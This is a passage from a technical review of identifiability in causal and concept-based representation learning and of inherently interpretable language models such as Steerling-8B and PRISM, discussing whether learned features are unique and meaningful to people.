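Experiments can identify latent variables that nobody has labelled. In causal representation learning, latent variables may influence one another, and the goal is to recover both the variables and the graph of these influences. A perfect intervention gives one variable a new distribution that does not depend on its usual causes, while every other variable depends on its own causes as before.

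Suppose a machine draws rectangles whose width w is a standard Gaussian and whose height is h = w + n, where n is another, independent standard Gaussian. (Width and height are measured from typical values, so they can be negative.) From the rectangles alone, nobody can tell whether width influences height or height influences width, because either direction can produce the same joint distribution. Interventions reveal the direction. If an engineer changes the distribution of the width, the heights change too, but if she sets the height independently, the widths don't change.

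Interventions also help to find w and h in the pictures. If the engineer reduces the standard deviation of the width to ½, the log-density of a picture after the intervention minus its log-density before is

ln 2 − (3/2)w².

The term for how height depends on width is the same in both data sets and cancels, as does the unknown decoder. This is the subtraction behind the identifiable variational autoencoder, with the intervention as side information. Now suppose instead that she draws the height from a standard Gaussian that ignores the width. The difference is then

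w²/2 − wh,

which involves both variables. A difference that contains the square of just one quantity is therefore the mark of a variable with no causes among the other latent variables. The general proof finds such variables first and then works its way down the graph.

Moran and Aragam describe a 2023 theorem of this kind by Simon Buchholz, Goutham Rajendran and others. It assumes that the latent variables are Gaussian and influence one another linearly, while the decoder can be any differentiable function that never maps two different latent vectors to the same output. The data must include a baseline and, for every latent variable, a perfect intervention on that variable alone. The data then determine the whole causal graph and every latent variable, up to the order of the variables and a separate transformation of each.

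For d latent variables, this means d + 1 data sets. Another result in the review shows that fewer interventions are generally not enough. Even with a linear decoder, recovering the graph requires at least one per latent variable. Theorems that drop the Gaussian and linear assumptions require two perfect interventions on each variable. If an intervention only weakens or shifts the usual influences instead of cutting them, the data determine only which variables lie somewhere upstream of which others. Recovering the full graph then also requires assuming that it is sparse.

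Researchers can also use interventions to name latent variables. One model that Moran and Aragam describe is trained on cells in which biologists activated one gene at a time, and it learns which latent variable each gene acts on. Biologists can then interpret a latent variable from the genes assigned to it. But nobody can intervene on every factor behind a photograph, and experimenters can't set some properties, such as psychological traits.

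### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), replace interventions with filtered data and give up on recovering every latent variable. They write each observation as x = f(z), where z is a latent vector, and define a concept as a linear map A from latent vectors to one or more numbers. An observation has the concept with value b if

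Az = b.

An atomic concept's value is a single number, the dot product a·z for some vector a. Redness and size could be atomic concepts, and "small and dark red" would be a concept that combines them.

The definition is permissive because f can be almost any function, so the latent space is not fixed in advance. For example, the area of a rectangle is not linear in its width and height, but is linear in a latent space whose coordinates are area and height. The restriction is instead on how the data are generated.

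The researcher needs one unfiltered data set, with an arbitrary latent density p(z), and several filtered ones. To collect a filtered set, someone keeps examples that appear to have a certain value b of a concept. The judgement can be noisy, and the theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² throughout. For an atomic concept, the filtered density is then proportional to

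p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)²/(2σ²)).

Suppose σ is 1, and one filtered set contains rectangles that look about 3 wide and another contains rectangles that look about 5 wide. Subtracting the log-density in the first set from that in the second leaves

2w + constant.

The unknown density p and every latent variable except the width have cancelled. Any other model of this form that fits the data must produce the same difference, so its version of the width can differ only in scale and shift. With more concepts, each comparison with the unfiltered data gives a weighted sum of the concepts' values and their squares, and the proof has to separate these terms.

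A total of n + 2 data sets, one unfiltered and the rest filtered, is typically enough to recover n atomic concepts. The concepts have to be linearly independent, and their target values must vary between sets. Every pair of concepts also has to be separable, so if someone filters for redness only together with size, the two can't be distinguished from the data. For five concepts in a process with 1,000 latent variables, seven data sets are enough, whereas the interventional approach needs at least 1,000 interventions. The proof method behind the identifiable variational autoencoder would require 11 data sets. The result doesn't cover latent variables outside the chosen concepts.

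Rajendran and colleagues based a training method on the subtraction. A network learns to distinguish each filtered set from the unfiltered one, and its last layer has the same form as the log-density difference. In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent variables, linear R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 and the MCC from 0.86 to 0.98.

Rajendran and colleagues have less direct evidence from large models. They embedded pictures of simple objects with two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and used labels to find a direction for each property. Pictures of the same shape had similar values along the shape direction, and the values from the two versions were roughly linearly related. These results fit the idea that concepts are linear, but they do not test recovery from filtered data, and Rajendran and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's training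 objective differs from their theory. They also report that a technique based on their definition made the language model LLaMA answer more questions correctly on a test of truthfulness, which supports the usefulness of the definition but not the uniqueness theorem.

### Concepts behind the features of a trained network

In all these designs, people decide which concepts or variables to look for. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools extract concepts from a trained network without that guidance, and different runs may return different concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concept extraction as a problem of identifying latent variables. The concepts are hidden random variables, and the network's internal features are the data they generate. A model in their framework consists of a distribution over concepts and a mixing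 process that turns concepts into features, possibly with some randomness.

They illustrate the ambiguity with a network that has only two possible feature values, u and v, each occurring half the time. Two models explain this equally well:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | a in ¾ of cases, b in ¼ | c in ½ of cases, d in ½ |
| Mixing | a gives u with probability ⅔ and v with ⅓; b always gives v | c always gives u; d always gives v |
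| Concept behind v | a or b, equally likely | d |

Someone who observes v can only guess the concept under model 1, but can know it with certainty under model 2. More data would not show which model is correct, because the two differ only in whether the randomness comes from the concepts or from the mixing.

Squires and Ravikumar exclude such cases by requiring all permitted models to share the same random stage. Each model first applies its own function, which must keep different concepts distinct, to the concepts. The shared stage then adds randomness, such as independent Gaussian noise, that keeps different distributions different. If two such models give the same features, their concepts are versions of each other, and each model can be converted into the other.

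The remaining conversions are those that pass both tests in Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem, one for the distribution and one for the mixing. Squires and Ravikumar extend the theorem to mixing with randomness, and their version includes known results about independent component analysis and dictionary learning as special cases. A designer can use it to check whether a proposed extraction method has a unique answer, but it doesn't make the answers of existing tools unique. A "concept" in this framework need not be one that any person has.

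### What each route costs

The table compares the data requirements for n chosen concepts in a process with d latent variables.

| Route | What people must supply | What the theory or design settles |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | n concept labels for each training example | Which unit predicts which concept |
| Output labels only | One label per example, in a task without shortcuts | The concepts, up to order and relabelling, and the rule |
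| Interventions | A baseline and d perfect interventions, if the variables are Gaussian and their influences linear | All d latent variables and their causal graph |
| Filtered data | An unfiltered set and n + 1 filtered ones | The n chosen concepts, up to order, scale and shift |
| Extraction without supervision | Nothing beyond the network's features | Depends on the constraints |

Counting data sets can underestimate the work that filtering takes. To collect rectangles that look about 3 wide, someone has to judge the width of many rectangles and discard most of them, which can take as much work as labelling. Filtering takes little work mainly when the judgements already exist, for example in captions. Interventions can also take little extra work if a laboratory performs them routinely, but then the number of latent variables is the obstacle.

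These approaches can also be combined. Once interventions or side information have separated the latent variables, a few concept labels can be enough to match each variable to its concept. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) presents two methods for this matching step, one of which is linear and has a guarantee for a finite number of labels. In one comparison, a neural network did the matching slightly more accurately but took 100 times as much computing time. This approach uses labels only to name features that are already separate, whereas a concept bottleneck model also uses them to learn the features.

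## Language models built to be interpretable

People can label about a hundred concepts in a collection of bird photographs, but a language model deals with almost everything people write about. Designers of interpretable language models therefore either use other models to write the labels, or let training choose the features and name them afterwards. Either way, the features are part of the calculation that predicts a token, so the causal test is fairly easy to pass. It is harder to know whether a second training run would produce the same features.

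The survey by Gao and colleagues sorts these designs into five groups. Functional transparency builds a network from readable functions, as in additive models. Concept alignment ties units to named concepts. Representational decomposability splits the representation into separate parts, as in a Backpack language model, which gives every word several fixed sense vectors and predicts from a weighted sum of them. Explicit modularisation sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. Latent sparsity keeps the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, but restricts its connections or its activity. Gao and colleagues warn that none of these structures guarantees that a network's parts have clear meanings, since a sparse feature can still respond to several unrelated things.

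### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs that belongs to the concept-alignment group. It is a diffusion language model, trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the rest of a text. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens.

No existing list of concepts covered such varied text, so the team built one automatically. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Clustering the tags and removing duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages, typically of 150 to 256 tokens. Each label records that a concept occurs in a passage, but not where.

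The team also tested whether the concepts' names make sense to people. Volunteers saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well several names fitted them, from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or 2.08. This is good evidence for the names, but it covers only 34 concepts. In an earlier phase with 100 concepts, participants judged the words to form a recognisable concept in only 55 per cent of responses.

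The concepts enter the model just before its output layer. Let s be the hidden state there, which is the model's representation of one token in its context. The concept module splits it into three parts:

s = k + u + ε, with k = Σ kᵢKᵢ and u = Σ uⱼUⱼ.

The number kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the known concept i is present, and Kᵢ is a learned vector for that concept. The second sum has the same form, but covers about 100,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is what remains of s after subtracting both sums.

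The output layer is linear, so a token's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts. If the concept "cooking" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector has a dot product of 3 with the output weights for "oven", the concept adds 2.4 to the score of "oven".

Training adds a separate pressure for each part to the usual loss for predicting tokens:

- **Known concepts.** The activations of a concept at the hidden tokens t of a passage give a probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ). Training compares this probability with the passage's label.
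- **Unknown concepts.** Their sum u has to reconstruct what is left of s after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts.
- **Separation.** A penalty on the covariance between k and u discourages the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones.
- **Residual.** Training randomly removes parts of ε, so that predictions cannot rely on it too much.

Early in training, the correct labels replace the predicted concepts in the sum, and later they do so only part of the time. This limits leakage, because the labels contain no information beyond the concepts.

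### What the labels determine

After training, the concept module that Madsen and colleagues call a bottleneck does not restrict what reaches the output layer. The residual is defined as s − k − u, so the three parts always add up to s, and the output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the module. Changing a concept therefore changes the output only if the residual stays fixed. Any other network's hidden state can also be decomposed exactly, for example into the atoms of a sparse autoencoder and its error, but Steerling's training shaped the hidden state to suit the decomposition. A stricter version with no residual would be a real bottleneck, but in tests at about 1 billion parameters it performed so much worse that the team kept the residual.

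Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an inherently interpretable model. Its explanatory variables must take part in the computation, and the explanation must correctly predict the effects of interventions. Training must have included interventions of that kind. The descriptions of the variables must be accurate, and the variables must account for enough of the output. None of these conditions requires the variables to be unique, though Madsen and colleagues recognise that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, and they criticise sparse autoencoders for learning different features from different seeds. They respond that all training runs share one list of concepts and one form of decomposition.

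The labels determine which unit stands for each known concept, such as "cooking", apart from mistakes by the labelling model. They do not determine where in a passage the concept is active. For example, with two hidden tokens, the activations 0.9 and 0, 0 and 0.9, or 0.68 and 0.68 all give a probability of 0.9 for the passage.

The labels don't directly determine the vectors Kᵢ either. These depend on how the model learns to predict tokens, so two runs could detect "cooking" in the same places but learn different values for what it adds to the score of "oven". The team had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens whose scores its vector raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests that most vectors fit their names reasonably well, but it doesn't show that another run would learn the same vectors.

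### What could make the unknown concepts unique

The losses for the unknown concepts depend only on their sum, and different parts can add up to the same sum. Sparsity can exclude some of these alternatives, because the module keeps only the largest activations for each token. But as discussed earlier, sparsity doesn't determine the direction of a concept such as "collie" if a more general concept, "dog", is active whenever "collie" is.

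The unknown concepts are therefore subject to the same uniqueness conditions as the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, and the design makes these conditions harder to meet. To save parameters, the design confines all 100,000 vectors Uⱼ to a space of 256 dimensions. Their coherence must then be at least 0.06, so even with the best arrangement of vectors, the coherence test could guarantee unique codes for at most eight active concepts. Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own vector. This removes the need to search for the directions after training, but they still overlap.

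The separation penalty only measures covariance, so it can miss other kinds of dependence between known and unknown concepts. For example, if two known concepts are independent and each occurs in half of all passages, the feature "exactly one of them is present" has no covariance with either. An unknown concept could therefore encode this feature without being penalized.

The penalty can also push the model away from the real latent variables when these are correlated, because it penalises correlation between the known and unknown features. Suppose that people have labelled the width w of rectangles but not their height h, and that w and h each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The penalty then applies to an unknown feature equal to h, but not to one equal to h − 0.6w, which is uncorrelated with w.

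Finally, under the conditions discussed earlier, predicting tokens determines the hidden state only up to a linear map. Training the model twice with different seeds and matching the unknown concepts between runs, as Nelson and colleagues did with the atoms of sparse autoencoders, would directly test whether those concepts recur. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues use are computed on one model at a time, so two runs could both score well with different unknown concepts.

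### The cost in accuracy

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion from a mixture with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score is within roughly 10 per cent of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The result is respectable, but the models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance.

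To measure the concept module's effect on performance, the team trained smaller models with and without it. Some were diffusion models and others were autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. According to the fitted trends, using ten times as much computation lowers an autoregressive model's loss by about 13 per cent without the module and 15 per cent with it. For diffusion models, the figures are about 11 and 15 per cent.

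This doesn't mean that concepts help. The list of concepts has a fixed length, so the module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues point out that this puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which makes the trend look steeper. The fits imply that autoregressive models with the module could eventually reach a lower loss than those without it, 1.19 against 1.86, but the margins of error are wide. The increase in loss from adding the module did not grow over the range tested, but the experiments don't establish how large it would be at a much larger scale.

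Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become more interpretable as they grow. In the small models, all four of their measures improved as computation increased. The table compares Steerling-8B with two predictions based on results from the small models. One prediction uses total computation, and the other uses model size and amount of data separately.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
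|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output from concepts (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Fit between vectors and names, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The team stresses that the known and unknown parts of Steerling-8B depended on each other less than a prediction based on computation alone had suggested. But a prediction based on model size and data fitted the small models better, and by that standard the parts were much more dependent than expected. The dependence was low for most of training and rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a training schedule that eventually hid up to 80 per cent of the tokens, just as the correct labels were replacing the model's own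 predictions less often.

Two of the other measures are less informative than they look. Almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model can easily achieve a small error. If ten concepts were present in each passage, a model that always gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.0027. The share of the output that comes from concepts includes both known and unknown ones, so a value of 0.88 doesn't show how much of a prediction a reader could put into words.

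### Steering

Anyone who knows a concept's vector can try to steer the model with it. The team adds the vector to the hidden states of the tokens being generated, from a chosen layer onwards. Researchers steer ordinary models the same way, but they have to estimate the vector after training, whereas Steerling already uses it to compute its output.

The team tested this on a version of the model from late in the main training run, before additional training on code and mathematics. For each of 72 random concepts, a language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how good the text was, both from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

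| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named and described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering with the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering with the vectors changed the subject of the text more than the prompt did, but it also made the text worse, and the prompt had the better combined score. Madsen and colleagues conclude that this version, which builds concepts into the output layer, did not steer reliably. They attribute this to the fact that the model was not steered during training.

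### Prototypes instead of labels

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, do without concept labels and tie each feature to examples from the training data. Their design, PRISM, also splits the last hidden state before the output layer:

s = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r.

The vectors pᵢ are prototypes and r is a residual. The activation aᵢ is the cosine between s and pᵢ if that cosine is positive and among the k largest, and zero otherwise. The largest models have 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which at most 32 are active for each token.

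Training optimises token prediction and keeps the residual small. It also pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of text, and each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. A reader can then interpret a prototype from the texts that activate it and the tokens it favours. For example, one prototype is active after phrases such as "cultivates in each student a sense of" and favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". The prototypes are built into the model, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named them after training.

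As in Steerling, the parts add up exactly to the hidden state. In small models trained on simple children's stories, adding the two terms that pull prototypes and hidden states together raised the loss only from 1.244 to 1.251, but it raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99. Two models can therefore predict text almost equally well with very different features, and the additional terms determine which kind the model learns.

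These terms do not guarantee a unique set of prototypes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, but other linear maps change the cosines, so models with identical predictions can have different active prototypes. Clustering methods also often have several good solutions, and the starting point can affect which one they reach.

Ley and colleagues prove theorems about the curvature of the loss. With the active prototypes held fixed, stronger clustering makes the effects of different prototypes more separate. This separation helps trace an output to influential training examples, which PRISM did about 470 times faster than a standard method. The theorems don't establish whether another training run would learn the same prototypes.

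Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with standard models that had the same transformer layers and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests.

| Parameters and data | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
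| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.5 | 17.9 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The performance loss seems to disappear in the fourth row, but that model came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer of them active, so size alone may not explain the improvement. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the standard model reached with 10 billion. Perplexity is a better measure of the performance loss than accuracy, because some of the accuracy tests are too hard for both models and make them look more alike than they are. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50 per cent, both 1.6-billion-parameter models scored about 52 per cent on either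 data set.

Prototypes also gave some control over the output. The team found 86 prototypes that made sexual words more likely and reversed their contributions while the model generated 50,000 texts. The average rating for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the quality of the text hardly changed. Because the team chose the prototypes by their effect on word choice, the result is stronger evidence of control over vocabulary than over meaning.

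In another test, small learned adjustments to the active prototypes raised average accuracy on four tasks by 2.7 percentage points. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.3 points, but the autoencoder had been trained on just 10 million tokens. Both experiments intervene on the output layer. Extending prototypes to earlier layers could also let readers see why a prototype became active, but this is still only planned.

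### Sparse connections

Steerling and PRISM leave the layers before the output as hard to read as those of any other transformer. Weight-sparse transformers, which Leo Gao and others at OpenAI presented in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), are designed to make the internal computation readable. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, the idea is that neurons respond to unrelated things because each has so many connections. Training therefore forces most weights to be zero from the start, instead of removing connections afterwards. This produces small circuits, each a group of connected units that performs a recognisable task.

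Sparse weights can rule out some rotations because mixed features need more connections than separate ones. The sparse decoders discussed earlier rely on the same effect, but their guarantee also requires observed variables that each depend on only one latent variable, which sparse weights alone don't ensure.

The sparsest network may also combine variables that people would keep apart. A network that only has to compute the perimeter could use one neuron for w + h. It would need one fewer connection than a network with separate neurons for w and h, because only one neuron would feed the output.

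The survey reports that sparse weights reduce a model's capability, run inefficiently on current hardware and are difficult to scale up. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models together with ordinary dense ones, with linear maps between their representations, aiming to use the sparse model's readable circuits to explain the dense model. This explanation is again post hoc, because the dense model can compute its outputs differently from the sparse one.

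### A claim of no trade-off

Barbiero and colleagues make the strongest claim about accuracy, reporting that language models built from the symmetries of their Standard Interpretable Model perform as well as equivalent opaque models, with no compromise on interpretability. Comparing equivalent models is a better way to test whether interpretability reduces performance than Steerling's comparison with other groups' models. But in Barbiero and colleagues' theory, full expressive power depends on the unrestricted residual, so their result doesn't show that a strict concept-only model is as capable.

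Their symmetries determine a concept at most up to an increasing function, and only if the concept is in the user's vocabulary. The residual has no vocabulary, and the premises do not make its features unique. The same is true of the unknown concepts in Steerling.

### Distance from the strongest models

None of these models performs nearly as well as the strongest current language models. PRISM has at most 1.6 billion parameters, and its accuracy on several tests is not far above chance. Steerling-8B is much larger, but Madsen and colleagues compare it with open models of similar size. At the end of its main training run, it did poorly on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), while the strongest models now solve nearly all the problems in both.

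Some of this gap comes from how Steerling was trained rather than from its interpretable design. Its training data included only slightly more than 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code, and the team blames the low scores on that shortage. Its results on tests of general knowledge and of resolving ambiguous sentences also got worse in the second half of training, which Madsen and colleagues trace to hiding too many tokens. A larger training budget and a better schedule for hiding tokens could fix both problems without changing the concept module. But a larger model would have more to represent, and the list of 33,732 named concepts would not grow unless someone extended it.

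## Whether recoverable features make a model interpretable

Steerling's unknown concepts and PRISM's prototypes take part in the computation, but nobody has shown that they are unique. Suppose that designers solved this problem and built a network whose features had an identifiability guarantee. To conclude that the network is interpretable, they would need an argument with four premises:

1. The data satisfy the assumptions of the identifiability theorem.
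2. Training on a finite sample gets close to the solution that the theorem singles out.
3. People understand the latent variables that the features match.
4. People can follow how the network computes its output from the features.

If all four premises are true, the features are unique and meaningful and the computation is readable, so the conclusion follows. But the theorem shows only that the features are unique if its assumptions hold and training succeeds. It doesn't support the premises about people.

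### A test with known latent variables

The true latent variables of real data are usually unknown, so Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a device whose latent variables they could set. The device is a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Its five latent variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They chose the settings so that their distribution matched each method's assumptions, which meant that only the physical process that turns settings into measurements could violate those assumptions.

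That process is simple. The colours affect the pixels almost linearly, except where the picture is overexposed, and a small neural network can reproduce the pictures closely. A network trained with labels can recover all five settings from a picture, so the pictures contain the information needed to do so.

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families:

- A contrastive method, based on the 2023 theorem by Simon Buchholz, Goutham Rajendran and others, compares pictures from before and after interventions on single latent variables. It had 60,000 pictures.
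- A multiview method looks for the latent variables that two groups of measurements have in common, such as the camera's pictures and the reading of an angle sensor.
- CITRIS learns from sequences in which the researchers record which variable they changed at each step.

They repeated the tests with a simulator that computes noiseless measurements from the same settings. The table shows the scores for two of the methods.

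| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² between features and their own latent variables (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between features and other latent variables (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The multiview method recovered the colours from the pictures and the light sensors, but it failed to recover the filter angles from the pictures and the angle sensors. This is surprising because each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The network learned to pass on the sensor's reading but did not find the same angle in the pictures. How much the filters dim the light depends on the difference between the two angles, and the individual angles show only in reflections at the edge of the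 picture. Gamella and colleagues suspect that this makes the angles hard to learn without labels.

The contrastive method probably failed because its implementation wrongly assumes that the same settings always produce the same picture. In practice, the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise. The method worked fairly well on the simulated pictures, which have no noise, although its score there may be somewhat inflated because correlated latent variables can raise the MCC of mixed features. Simulated and real pictures may also differ in other ways, so adding artificial noise to the simulator in small steps would test the explanation more directly.

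Noise can't fully explain the other two failures, because both methods did about as badly without it. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good training settings and reproduced the methods' original experiments on synthetic data, but they could not rule out the architecture or the amount of data as the cause. They also left out a step that CITRIS normally uses to choose between trained models, because that step requires the true latent variables. Leaving it out makes the test more realistic but may have lowered the score.

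These results are evidence against the methods as general tools, but the theorems remain true where their conditions hold. The sample is also small, with only three methods tested on one device. Still, the experiment tests both technical premises, and each seems to fail in at least one case.

### What the theorems leave out

Gamella and colleagues think that the theory is already quite advanced and that reliable software deserves as much attention. In *Position: An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) see more of the problem in the theory itself. Self-supervised learning trains networks on tasks made from unlabelled data, such as recognising that two altered images come from the same photograph.

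Their main example is SimCLR, a contrastive method that engineers introduced in 2020 without an identifiability theorem. The later theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues covers this kind of training only if the two pictures in a pair differ equally in all latent directions. Heavy cropping, which matters a great deal in practice, does not fit this assumption. A 2024 extension allows the size of the difference to vary between directions, but the theory can't yet explain why such networks sometimes fail to learn some of the latent information at all.

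Almost all identifiability theorems also assume infinite data and a perfect minimum of the loss, and they don't account for the starting weights. Reizinger and colleagues note that larger data sets help in practice, but that it is unclear whether they help by having more examples or more varied ones. The theorems suggest that variety matters, since extra time segments don't help the identifiable variational autoencoder if they all change the latent variables in the same way.

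Reizinger and colleagues call for a "singular identifiability theory" that would cover realistic data, finite samples and the course of training. Their proposal explains why the technical premises are doubtful, but it doesn't support those premises, because so far it is only a name and a list of research questions.

Another possible reply is to assume less, as Nelson and colleagues do in their theorems on agreement between training runs. But to show that the features are also correct, they too need an assumption about how the data were generated. They point out that the condition in the theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues is impossible to check without knowing the true latent variables.

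Some false assumptions can be detected from the data. If a model requires independent features and they are still dependent after long training, either the assumption is false or the training has failed. A good fit is weaker evidence that an assumption is true, because a model with a false assumption can still fit perfectly. For example, the identifiable variational autoencoder can do so when width and height are correlated.

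### Unique features without names

Suppose now that both technical premises are true. The features p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h, which have so far been unwanted mixtures of width w and height h, could then be the correct answer. Imagine a machine that draws rectangles by choosing p and q independently and evenly within a range, and then computes

w = 0.6p + 0.8q and h = 0.8p − 0.6q.

Linear independent component analysis would recover p and q, up to order, scale and sign. It would not return w and h, because they are not independent. The guarantee holds, but no everyday word means p. Rectangles grow with p, but calling it "size" would be slightly wrong, because size, measured as half the perimeter, also depends on q (w + h = 1.4p + 0.2q).

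*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) explains the problem by treating the person as a second observer. The world produces an image from latent variables. The network turns the image into features, and the person turns the same image into concepts from their own vocabulary. An identifiability theorem compares the features with the latent variables, but communication between the network and the person depends on how the features relate to the person's concepts.

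The latent variables that generate data can be very different from the concepts people use to describe it. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people can't describe, and "redness", which people understand at once, is not one of those causes. A colour-blind person may be unable to see a difference in wavelength that affects the picture. Vocabularies also differ between people with normal sight. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

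Marconato and colleagues call features aligned with a person's concepts if each feature depends on only one concept and, on average, either always rises or always falls as that concept increases. They compare this to giving the person a knob for each concept and a display of the features. If turning the knob for width moves one feature steadily in one direction, the person can name that feature "width". If w is the width minus its average, the feature w² depends on width alone but is not aligned, because it falls and then rises as width increases.

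Separating the latent variables is therefore not enough for alignment. However, many identifiability theorems guarantee that each feature is a continuous invertible function of one latent variable, and such a function always rises or always falls. The second condition then holds if the latent variable is one of the person's concepts, but the latent variable may not be one, as with p and q.

One reply is that people can learn new concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, expect that interpretation will sometimes reveal structure that people have to invent words for, and they cite evidence that concepts extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters. They also warn that people who look only for familiar concepts can miss structure that affects a model's behaviour, just as someone who looked only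 for width and height would never discover how the rectangle machine works.

The reply makes the premise about meaning plausible when there are only a few important features and an expert is willing to study them. It is less convincing for a representation with 100,000 features. Uniqueness still helps here, because a person who has learned what p means can reuse that knowledge when the model is retrained.

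### Many explanations of one small network

Even features with perfectly clear meanings can enter a computation that people can't explain in a unique way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute "a XOR b" (exactly one of the two). The meanings of the inputs and the output are known, so the only question is what happens in between. Here are two possible algorithms:

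- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right output when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

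They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one interpretation from the circuit search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than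 one candidate in their experiments.

Two facts make these numbers less alarming. First, XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the noise added in training, and these put few constraints on six hidden neurons. Second, not all of the explanations contradict each other. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, the network may contain both, and they conflict only if a researcher claims that each is the only mechanism. Still, Méloux and colleagues used strict criteria on a tiny network, and they see no reason to assume that the problem disappears in large ones.

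Designers can restrict the computation after the features, for example to a weighted sum. If no feature is a weighted sum of the others, the data determine the weights, and a reader can use the whole formula without searching for a simpler one. A model restricted this way usually loses some accuracy, as the additive networks and the strict concept bottlenecks do.

Training can also start from an algorithm. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, observe that an architecture modelled on an algorithm may lose its connection to that algorithm once training changes the weights. Their texture-recognition network starts with weights that exactly implement a known procedure for measuring image statistics, and training keeps the weights close to those values. They prove that, under a stability condition, the bound on the difference between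 training error and true error shrinks in proportion to how far the weights are allowed to move from their starting values.

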